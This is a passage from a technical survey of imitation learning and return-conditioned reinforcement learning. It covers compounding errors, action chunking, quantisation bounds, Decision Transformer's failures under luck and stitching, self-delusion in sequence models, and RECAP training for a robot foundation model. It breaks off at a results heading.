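The proof rests on a pair of systems with two state coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$. With one choice of the paper's parameter, they are:

| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.25x+0.375y+u$ | $-0.375x+0.5y+v$ |
| System B | $-0.94x+0.375y+u$ | $0.5y+v$ |

Both systems settle to zero without any control. In system A, $x$ would grow by 25% a step on its own, but its interaction with $y$ pulls it back.

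Near zero, all the demonstrations have $x=0$. There the expert in both systems chooses $u=-0.375y$ and $v=0$, which cancels the influence of $y$ on $x$. So $x$ stays at zero, $y$ halves at every step, and the recordings from the two systems look identical.

A smooth imitator that copies this behaviour must use roughly $u=kx-0.375y$, where the data do not determine $k$. The $y$ term cancels the influence of $y$, so at each step the imitator multiplies any deviation in $x$ by $1.25+k$ in system A and by $-0.94+k$ in system B. A deviation shrinks only if its factor lies between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide and the two factors are always 2.19 apart, so whatever $k$ is, a deviation grows by at least 9% a step in one of the systems. The experts avoid this by using corrections of opposite sign, $k=-1.25$ in A and $k=0.94$ in B.

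The first deviation comes from a different part of the state space, where half of the demonstrations begin. The learner can only approximate the complicated function that gives the right action there, so it arrives near zero with $x$ slightly off. Extra demonstrations make this deviation smaller, but none of them show how to correct it.

The argument depends on the dynamics being unknown. If they were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that execution error is then at most a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, whatever the horizon.

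### Simulation and ways out

They also simulated a four-dimensional version of system A that was slightly less unstable. The imitators were small feed-forward networks trained on 8,192 demonstrations and tested for up to 32 steps. As squared-error training continued, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the deviation during execution rose. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these did not build up, and over longer runs random actions did better than every learned policy. Diffusion Policy deviated less than squared-error cloning, and executing its actions in chunks reduced the deviation further. The simulation included neither transformers nor binned actions.

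Why might more complicated policies do better, when the expert is deterministic and there is only one good action to represent? Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with an even smaller problem,

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho x_t+u_t,$$

where the learner knows $\rho>1$ but not whether the sign $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose $\rho=1.5$. A fixed rule $u=kx$ gives the factors $k+1.5$ and $k-1.5$, and at least one of them makes the deviation grow.

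A policy that alternates between $u=-1.5x$ and $u=1.5x$ avoids this problem. One of the two actions cancels the deviation, so the deviation triples at most once before vanishing. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the effect of its first action. If the policy chooses between the two actions at random at each step, the deviation vanishes within five steps with probability 31/32, but otherwise grows to 243 times its original size. A suitable discontinuous policy can also succeed.

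Each of these policies breaks one of the conditions that define a simple imitator. So do action chunks, because later actions in a chunk depend on an earlier state, and diffusion policies, because their randomness can vary with the state. Breaking a condition does not guarantee that errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a weaker bound for a broad class of random policies with a smooth average action. Under this bound, either the error still grows exponentially, or it shrinks more slowly with extra data than the error on demonstrations does.

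### Unstable systems and well-spread data

A second family of systems is unstable without the expert's control. For every algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, some system in this family has an expected execution error of at least a constant times $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n,1\}$. This holds even if the algorithm uses memory, randomness, action chunks or discontinuous policies. The proof requires a state with enough coordinates, 37 for a task of 50 steps, so the tricks for the one-dimensional problem do not contradict it.

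Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the states it visits are spread smoothly over a region around its usual path. The demonstrations then include the right responses to the states that small errors lead to.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned this into a method for collecting demonstrations. In half of the demonstrations, a program adds random noise to each of the expert's actions before the robot executes it, but records the action the expert intended. The rest have no added noise. They proved that, for smooth systems that are stable under the expert's control, the ratio of the execution error to the error on the mixed data then grows at most in proportion to the length of the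 task.

The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most corrective examples. This means the noise does not have to reach every state. The clean half matters because noise also shifts the average path, so a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep a small error however much data it has.

On the simulated HalfCheetah, this did about as well as DAgger without further rounds of expert input. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance at high noise levels.

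### Why action chunks can stop errors from growing

Zhang and colleagues also explain how action chunks can help when the system is stable on its own. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy does not react to the deviation, so the system's stability has time to shrink it. Suppose that a deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step under fixed commands, but that each new decision by the learned policy can triple it. If the policy decides at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of $3\times0.9=2.7$ each time. If it decides every 11 steps, the factor for the whole chunk is

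$$3\times0.9^{11}\approx0.94,$$

and errors die out.

Their theorem has the same form. The required chunk length is proportional to $1/\log(1/\rho)$ and grows only logarithmically with the other constants. Beyond that length, the execution error is at most a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, however long the task. The proof assumes that some policy could produce each chunk by acting in an imagined system, and that the policy and system are stable together. Ordinary training does not guarantee this.

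The theory concerns the number of actions the robot executes before it takes a new observation. Predicting a long chunk and using only its first action does not help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool-Hang, with full state information and a deterministic neural network as the demonstrator. Executing slightly more actions from each chunk raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the predicted chunk mattered much less.

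Action chunks may suit robot arms because the arms' actions are often target positions, which a fast low-level controller tracks, much like the joint controllers on the Digit humanoid. This controller makes the system that the policy acts on more stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunks made performance much worse there.

### How much of this applies to real tasks

Chunks succeed partly because of stability, but another reason, perhaps a more important one, is that they help policies imitate demonstrators who use memory. Human demonstrators pause, remember what they have just done and follow plans that a single camera image does not show. Zeng and colleagues trained policies with a two-frame memory in four simulated environments. When the demonstrator used only the current state, executing one action at a time tended to work best. Executing several actions before replanning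 helped mainly when the demonstrator used memory. When policies received a long enough history as input, those that replanned most frequently did best.

They also found results on Tool-Hang that conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues used too little data, or that the difference came from their demonstrator, which succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the demonstrator's successful runs could have made its behaviour look as if it depended on memory.

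*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* separates two possible causes of the improvement, the chunks themselves and the use of older observations. A *delayed policy* chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on the observation from $k$ steps earlier, when the robot had drifted less. For a class of smooth systems, an ordinary policy's error can grow as $2^H$, while chunks and delays both reduce the bound to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $H=100$ and $k=10$, the bound falls from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee.

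In its experiments with diffusion policies, the success rates in percent were:

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 LIBERO tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay was enough on LIBERO but not on Tool-Hang. Choosing a random delay at each step recovered most of the difference. The paper concludes that a policy trained on chunks acts partly like an ensemble, because it has learned to predict each action from several earlier observations.

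*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal changed one action by about as much as a typical policy error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and measured the deviation over the next 24 steps. The deviation at least halved, with a clear trend, in no more than 5.5% of states in any dataset. It at least doubled in 3% to 31% of states, depending on the dataset. In most states it did neither.

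Over only eight steps, deviations clearly grew in between 40% and 85% of states, because they typically rose quickly and then levelled off. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth but rarely shrank the deviation. In these tasks, therefore, deviations neither shrink steadily, as Zhang and colleagues assume, nor grow exponentially without limit.

### What quantisation adds to the error

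Quantisation adds a rounding error that remains even if the network learns perfectly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses how this error accumulates when a policy learns quantised actions with cross-entropy.

For a random expert, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q .$$

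The left side is how much less reward the learned policy $\hat\pi$ gets than the expert $\pi^*$, when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\varepsilon_q$ is the quantisation error. $\lesssim$ means that constants are left out. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps quadruples the quantisation term, but would multiply a term that grew as $1.05^H$ by about 130.

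This bound has two main conditions. The expert's trajectories must be stable, in a version of the earlier definition that allows for random dynamics. The policy must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense called *total variation continuity*:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\pi(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le\kappa(\lVert x-x'\rVert).$$

The total variation distance TV is the smallest possible probability that two draws, one from each distribution, differ. If $\kappa(r)=2r$ and the robot is 0.01 off course, the draws can be paired so that the policy chooses the same action as on the correct path at least 98% of the time. The deviation then usually has no effect on the robot's next action, and a stable system reduces the deviation. An ordinary smooth regression policy changes its action slightly after every deviation, and this feedback causes the growth in systems A and B.

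### Why bins can be safer than learned codes

A deterministic expert cannot satisfy total variation continuity unless its action stays constant over whole regions, because any two different actions count as completely different, however close they are. Cao and Xie therefore use a relaxed condition that ignores differences below a small threshold. For an expert whose action changes by at most $L$ per unit of state, bins meet this condition because they move every action by at most $\varepsilon_q$. Two states a distance $r$ apart have binned actions at most

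$$Lr+2\varepsilon_q$$

apart. With $L=1$, $r=0.005$ and $\varepsilon_q=0.01$, this is 0.025.

A learned codebook may have no such limit. Its training usually minimises the average error on the demonstrations, so it can place two nearly identical actions far apart if they are rare in the data. Cao and Xie constructed a stable system with a smooth expert in which the codebook's average error is of order $\varepsilon_q$, but the robot loses a constant amount of reward per step no matter how small $\varepsilon_q$ becomes. Since their example assumes unlimited data, more demonstrations would not help. When they added Gaussian noise to the system, the loss per step shrank only as $1/|\log\varepsilon_q|$, so reducing the average error from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only halve the loss.

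Cao and Xie describe a failure that can happen, but they don't show that learned tokenisers usually fail. ActionCodec and OAT both outperformed plain bins in their developers' tests. The first VQ-VLA tokeniser, which was trained on movements that didn't suit the task, is closer to the failure Cao and Xie describe.

FAST is counted among the safer designs because it rounds to evenly spaced values, although it rounds the coefficients of a cosine transform rather than the actions themselves. With FAST's multiplier of 10, rounding changes each coefficient by at most 0.05. The transform preserves the total squared error, so the root-mean-square error in a decoded movement is also at most 0.05 on the normalised scale, even for a movement unlike any in the training data.

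### Acting on a simulated path

For policies that are not smooth enough, Cao and Xie propose also learning a model of the system. The program observes the real state once, at the start of a task. It then alternates between using the policy to choose a quantised action and using the model to predict the next state. The robot executes the resulting list of actions without observing its real state again.

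The policy now takes only simulated states as input, which should remain close to the demonstrations, so real deviations cannot affect its actions. This reduces the quantisation term in the bound from $H^2\varepsilon_q$ to $H\varepsilon_q$. Cao and Xie also proved that no method in a broad class can do better than order $H\varepsilon_q$ in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

The method requires a stable system and a model that is accurate over the whole task, and the robot cannot respond if somebody moves an object. Cao and Xie suggest using the method over shorter stretches. This would closely resemble action chunking, which Zhang and colleagues also describe as running a policy on an imagined system.

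### What the two results imply together

The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to simple imitators whatever their network architecture, including a transformer that receives one state and outputs one smooth action by regression. It does not apply to the walking controllers for Digit, which use a history of observations, or to π0, which samples whole chunks of actions from a distribution that varies with the scene. This does not prove that these systems succeed, only that this bound cannot be used to show that they can fail.

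Cao and Xie's guarantee does not contradict the lower bound either. With binned actions and a deterministic expert, it is useful only if the expert reacts weakly enough to changes in the state, compared with how strongly the system reacts to changes in the action. In systems A and B, a change in the action passes in full to the next state, so $L$ would have to be below 1. It is above 1 for both experts, so the guarantee is not useful there. Binning the actions would not by itself make this pair safe to imitate.

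For systems that are unstable on their own, the stronger lower bound covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, including those that quantise actions. For stable systems, Cao and Xie proved that total variation continuity also prevents exponential growth when a policy's actions are random and real-valued rather than binned. The loss of such a policy is at most of order $H$ times its total error on the expert's states. When the expert is deterministic, the noise that makes the policy continuous in this sense adds to that error, much as rounding does for bins.

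## Why predicting good outcomes differs from choosing well

Better copying would reduce the errors described so far, but a policy that has learned its data perfectly can still choose badly. Decision Transformer predicts which action accompanied the requested return in the recordings. A good return may have come from luck, or from information that the demonstrator had but the model's input lacks. Neither problem depends on whether the model represents actions as bins or as real numbers.

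### A gamble that pays half the time

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with one decision and three actions, each taken in a third of the recordings. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. The other gamble has a lower average and never gives exactly 1.

Suppose the user requests a return of 1. By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned the data perfectly chooses action $a$ with probability

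$$\pi(a\mid R=1)=\frac{\beta(a)\,P(R=1\mid a)}{P(R=1)},$$

where $\beta(a)$ is the share of recordings that contain $a$. The top of the fraction is $\tfrac13\times1$ for the safe action and $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12$ for the gamble, so the policy plays safe two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time. Its average reward is

$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17.$$

Always playing safe would earn a return of 1. More data cannot close this gap, because the recordings with a return of 1 include the winning gambles but not the losing ones.

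Taking the most likely action instead of sampling would solve this example. But if the recordings contained the gamble 60% of the time and the safe action 20%, their weights would be 0.3 and 0.2, so the most likely action would be the gamble.

### Goals that do not depend on luck

Paster and colleagues proved which goals such a policy can reach every time. Let $I(\tau)$ be some outcome of a trajectory $\tau$, such as its return, and let $z$ be a requested value that occurs in the data. With unlimited data and the whole history as input, the policy reliably achieves $z$ if and only if

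$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)$$

at every step, where $p$ describes the recordings. In words, knowing that a trajectory reached the goal must reveal nothing extra about how the environment responded to the actions. The gamble breaks this condition, because it wins in half of all recordings but in every recording with a return of 1. (An earlier version of the theorem also covered policies that see only the current state. Paster and colleagues corrected it after other researchers found a counterexample.)

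Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average over similar trajectories. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the environment's next state. A cluster of winning gambles would give away the result, so training discourages it.
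2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from these averages instead of the original returns.

In the gambling example, each cluster would ideally contain one action. Wins and losses from the first gamble would then share the label −2.5, and a request for 1 would match only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recordings came from a player who used only that column and hoped for this mistake, and half from a nearly perfect player. The other game was a shortened version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The highest average returns, where 1 is the maximum, were:

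| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's score of 0.80 on Connect Four is doubtful. According to the paper's text, return conditioning scores no more than 0.2 on this game, and a version with a plain feed-forward network scored 0.24. ESPER scores highest either way, but whether Decision Transformer beats conservative Q-learning depends on which figure is right.

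Decision Transformer played 2048 no better when trained on all five million recorded steps than when trained on 5% of them. Conservative Q-learning solved the gambling task because a value function averages over wins and losses.

This problem rarely shows up on standard benchmarks because most of their environments are almost deterministic. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ESPER had a mean score of 64.2 and Decision Transformer 62.7 in the same set-up, so ESPER's averaging of returns did no harm there. But ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its two competing training aims make it sensitive to settings.

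Luck can also come from other players. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high recorded return may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier method labels actions with the return they would earn against the strongest possible opponent, but these labels are accurate only if the environment is otherwise deterministic.

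### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave three conditions under which return conditioning comes close to the requested return:

- *Coverage.* From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$.
- *Near-determinism.* Each action leads to its usual reward and next state, except with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
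- *Consistency.* The request falls by each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

With unlimited data, and rewards between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, the policy then falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

on average. In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so a request for the best possible return produces the best possible policy if the data contain that return.

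Coverage matters even when the environment is only slightly random. Suppose that a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but 99% of the recordings contain the bad action. Each action then accounts for half the successes, since $0.01\times0.99=0.99\times0.01$. A policy that copies the successes chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, although always choosing the good action would succeed in 99%. Here $\alpha$ is about 0.02, and the bound allows a shortfall of 0.525 from the requested 1, close to the actual 0.5. If the recordings contained both actions equally often, the policy would choose the good one 99% of the time for the same request.

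Predicting good outcomes can therefore work well for choosing actions in nearly deterministic environments, as long as the data cover the good actions. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies related methods that repeatedly act, collect new data and retrain. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it proves that behaviour is nearly optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. The proof covers two special cases and a version that always keeps some random exploration. In environments that are already random, a tiny change to the environment can make the success rate jump.

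Even without randomness, good returns can be too rare to learn from. In another example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first choice in a task of $H$ steps leads to one of two routes. The better route gives a reward of 1 per step, but the recorded policy continues along it with probability 10% at each step. The other gives 0.5 per step, and the recorded policy continues with probability 50%. A moderate return is therefore more likely to have come from the worse route. Only a return above $H/2$ must have come from the better route, because the worse route cannot exceed $H/2$. The probability of such a return is at most $0.5\times10^{-H/2}$, which for 20 steps is one recording in 20 billion. A method that learns from single steps needs only enough examples of each step.

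### Copying successes as a cautious improvement

The gambling policy falls short of the best choice, but −0.17 is still better than the average of about −2.2 in its data. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact imitation of successful trajectories never lowers the success rate. The result covers trajectories that either succeed or fail, and includes random environments. If $V_0(s)$ is the recorded policy's chance of success from state $s$ and $V_+(s)$ is the chance after copying its successes, then

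$$\frac{V_+(s)-V_0(s)}{V_0(s)}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q_0(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q_0(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

where $Q_0(s,a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$, and $a$ varies as in the recordings. The improvement is large when the recorded choices made a big difference to the outcome. In the example with 99% and 1%, the right side is about 24, and success rises from 2% to 50%.

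Copying successful attempts improves results very little when the choice of action barely affects success. Russo considers two actions that appear equally often and succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Copying the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. Repeating the procedure on fresh data would help, but each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by only 1.02, so it would take about 230 rounds to choose that action 99% of the time.

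The guarantee requires that "success" match the real objective, and it may not match if every return above some threshold counts as a success. In Russo's illustration, one action reliably returns about 0.9, while 99 others average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold picks out the reliable action and works better than the exact method, but a very high one favours the volatile actions and makes the policy worse than its data. To avoid this risk, Russo describes scaling returns to between 0 and 1, then labelling each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its return. A trajectory with a return of 0.7 then counts as a success 70% of the time, and the guarantee applies to the average return.

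### Joining the good halves of two recordings

A set of recordings can contain every step of a good route without containing the whole route. Combining parts of different recordings into a better one is called *stitching*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty with stitching as Decision Transformer's central limitation. A small deterministic graph, adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, shows the reason:

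| Start | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (half of the recordings from A) | A → C | C → dead end | 0 |
| A (the other half) | A → D | D → dead end | 0 |
| B (all recordings from B) | B → C | C → goal | 1 |

The data contain every step of the best route from A, which is A → C → goal, but no recording follows the whole route. Every recording from A has a return of 0, so requesting a return of 1 there matches nothing in the data. If the request is 0, the policy goes to C half the time, but the request is still 0 at C, so it continues to the dead end. Even unlimited data of this kind would not help.

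Q-learning succeeds because it works with single steps. In a deterministic environment without discounting, it looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. At C, the step to the goal has value 1 and the step to the dead end has value 0. The step A → C therefore has value $0+\max(1,0)=1$, while A → D has value 0. The value of C is the same for both starting points, so what the recordings from B reveal about it also improves the choice at A.

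Decision Transformer's memory makes stitching harder. Even if the user changed the requested return to 1 at C, the model's input would still include the step from A, and every recording that began with A → C ended at the dead end. A policy that takes only the current state as input could use the recordings from B.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move round a wall. Some recordings went from the start to the top of the area, and others went from the left side to the goal. Decision Transformer failed completely, because its history showed that it had begun at the start, and every recording from there continued to the top. A return-conditioned feed-forward network without memory did almost as well as two value-based methods, because copying the recorded actions brought it to places from which the second group of recordings led to the goal. When the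 researchers added recordings that led away from the start in another direction, this network failed too. One of the value-based methods also struggled, so a value function does not guarantee success in practice.

### Repairs for stitching

Most fixes reintroduce an estimate of value. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* uses a learned value function to relabel the recorded returns. In the graph, the step A → C would get the label 1 instead of 0, and a policy without memory, conditioned on a return of 1, would then go from A to C and on to the goal. Elastic Decision Transformer instead varies the length of the history so the model can ignore a poor beginning. Other methods generate waypoints for the policy to aim for, according to the review of earlier work in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026).

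*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) updates the request at every step to the best return that any recording achieved from the current state. The method estimates this return by supervised learning, without Q-learning's step-by-step updates. In a deterministic environment, the resulting policy is at least as good as any that standard return conditioning can produce. In the graph, the request becomes 1 at C, and the policy reaches the goal from there. But at A the best recorded return is still 0, so the policy goes to C only half the time. An extension that looks several steps ahead removes this weakness. In random environments, the best recorded return may have been luck, as in the gambling example. The method outperformed Decision Transformer in the paper's tests, which included simulated robots and mazes.

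*QHyer* (2026) replaces the return-to-go with a learned Q-value. In sample paths plotted for a medium-sized AntMaze, both QHyer and implicit Q-learning joined segments from different parts of the data into a route to the goal. A few paths are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the earlier AntMaze scores, where Decision Transformer did far worse than the methods with a learned Q-function.

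Another approach is to improve the data and leave the learner unchanged. On a real robot, two recordings rarely pass through exactly the same state, so joining them requires a short connecting movement. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) looks for valuable segments that no recording connects, proposes a sequence of actions to bridge them, and checks it before adding the result to the data. This can shorten detours, combine successful demonstrations, or lead from a failed attempt to a successful ending. In the graph, it would add the missing recording A → C → goal, which any of these policies could then copy.

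### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

In the gambling example, the recorded player had no inside knowledge. Human demonstrators often have some, which creates another problem that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls *self-delusion*.

In one example, a prize is in one of two closed boxes and a frog is in the other, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Half of them therefore read "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize".

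A sequence model trained on these recordings correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and that choice becomes part of the history. In the recordings, "box 1" was always followed by "prize", so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is 50%, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is.

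The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, something imposed from outside that carries no information about its usual causes. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

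The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention. The second formula leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would choose $a$. The chance that the prize is in box 1 stays at ½ until the model opens it. If the model finds a frog there, the prize must be in box 2.

When a model makes several decisions in a row, self-delusion also leads to worse choices. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six. The estimated probability that machine 3 is the best then rises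 from 20% to 33% after a loss. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, the estimate falls to 8%.

Each version ran three times for 20 rounds. The model that treated its actions as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five rounds paid out. The model that treated its actions as interventions was playing mostly the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three short runs are only an illustration, but the formulas predict the same difference.

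Conditioning on a chosen goal can cause the same error. A model conditioned on a high return predicts as if the hidden facts were more favourable, even though the user's request has not changed them. Ortega and colleagues therefore argue that planning by conditioning on a goal does not work in general.

### Learning to treat actions as interventions

The second formula requires information about how the hidden fact influenced the expert, which a model trained only on recorded sequences lacks. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and its action is added to the history. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then gives the correct action, and the loss compares the model's prediction with this answer. The model thus learns from histories in which its own actions add no information about the hidden fact beyond what the history already contained.

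This resembles DAgger, which also asks an expert to correct the learner's choices, but has a different purpose. DAgger deals with unfamiliar situations that result from copying errors, so DAgger matters less as the copying improves, but self-delusion remains even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

A fixed set of recordings cannot replace the expert here. If the model chooses box 2 where the expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 does not help, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such data alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden facts.

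The problem does little harm when the model's observations already reveal what the expert knew. If the boxes were transparent, the model's own choice would add no information about the prize, and both formulas would give the same answer. The same is true for a robot that sees everything the demonstrator used, but may not be for one that copies a person who felt an object's weight or remembered an earlier instruction.

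### Retraining on the model's own attempts

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found that a model can also correct itself without an expert, by acting and learning from the results. They trained a small transformer on recordings of experts opening a 15-switch padlock. The experts knew the whole code, but its last five settings changed from game to game, so the model could not know them. The model still predicted that the lock would open once it had set those five switches.

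The researchers then let the model play, labelled its failures as failures and trained it on those games. The gap between its predicted chance that the lock was open and the true chance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games it solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the missing part of the code.

Retraining also helps with another problem, in which the model chooses as if a worse player will make its later moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game of three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. Suppose the recordings come from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so two thirds of the winning games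 start with a heart. A model that copies the winners will also start with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then play two more diamonds.

If the model plays, keeps its winning games and learns to copy them, the odds of starting with a diamond double in each later round:

| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
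| After copying the winners once | 33% | 67% |
| Twice | 50% | 75% |
| Three times | 67% | 83% |
| Four times | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of this kind converges to an optimal policy for tasks that end in success or failure, if the first policy has some chance of trying each action in every state. The proof assumes exact learning and finitely many states and actions.

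Another test of the idea used noughts and crosses, with a transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. The model was asked to win and played against random opponents, with a draw counting as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second, although it had always moved first in the new games. Each round required 10,000 new games. That much practice is easy in a board game but slow and sometimes risky on a physical robot.

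## Training robot transformers with reward

Practice on a physical robot is slow, but a few hundred attempts can improve a large model. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had robots make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, then trained the model that controlled them on the results. π\*0.6 is a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 and, like π0.7, uses knowledge insulation. The training method, RECAP, estimates whether each recorded action helped and gives the model that estimate as a short piece of text.

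### A value function with 201 bins

A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The program assigns a reward of −1 to every step except the last, which gets 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure. In a successful attempt, the return from any point is therefore the negative of the number of steps remaining. Dividing by the maximum episode length for the task puts the values between −1 and 0.

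A separate network learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It has the same design as the policy but a smaller backbone, with 670 million parameters. Amin and colleagues sort the returns into 201 bins and train the network with cross-entropy, then compute a single value from the predicted probabilities:

$$V(o)=\sum_b p(b\mid o)\,v(b),$$

where $v(b)$ is the return that bin $b$ represents. Averaging over bins would steer a robot into the obstacle if the bins were actions. Here it is correct, because a value is by definition an average over possible outcomes. π\*0.6 thus quantises returns but moves the robot with continuous actions.

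### From advantage to a text label

The advantage compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

When training on a robot's own attempts, Amin and colleagues use $N=50$, which is one second of movement. Suppose that the value function predicts 600 more steps, and one second later it predicts 520. The robot used 50 steps but got 80 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is $-50-520+600=30$. If it fumbled and the prediction rose to 700, the advantage would be −150. (The program does the same calculation with the rescaled values.)

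The program then reduces this number to a yes or no, using a threshold set for each task so that about 40% of the robot's recorded actions count as good, or about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow. The text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" goes into the model's input before the actions, and the model learns to predict the recorded actions given this label. At run time, the label is always positive.

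Bad actions therefore stay in the training data, and the model learns from them what a negative label means. During training the program leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the model can also use the classifier-free guidance that Yi and colleagues applied to bins. Amin and colleagues don't use guidance by default. They found that strong guidance made the robot's movements too aggressive, and chose moderate settings when they used it.

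### Human corrections

In some attempts, an expert watches and takes control when the robot makes a mistake. The program labels all of the expert's actions as positive, regardless of what the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well. It still uses the value function's predictions to label the robot's own actions in the same attempt.

Corrections show the model how to recover from serious errors and give it examples of actions it might never try. They are less useful for improving speed, because taking over interrupts the movement and even experts do so inconsistently. After each round of practice, Amin and colleagues retrain the value function and the policy on all the task's data, starting from the original pretrained weights to prevent drift.

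### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

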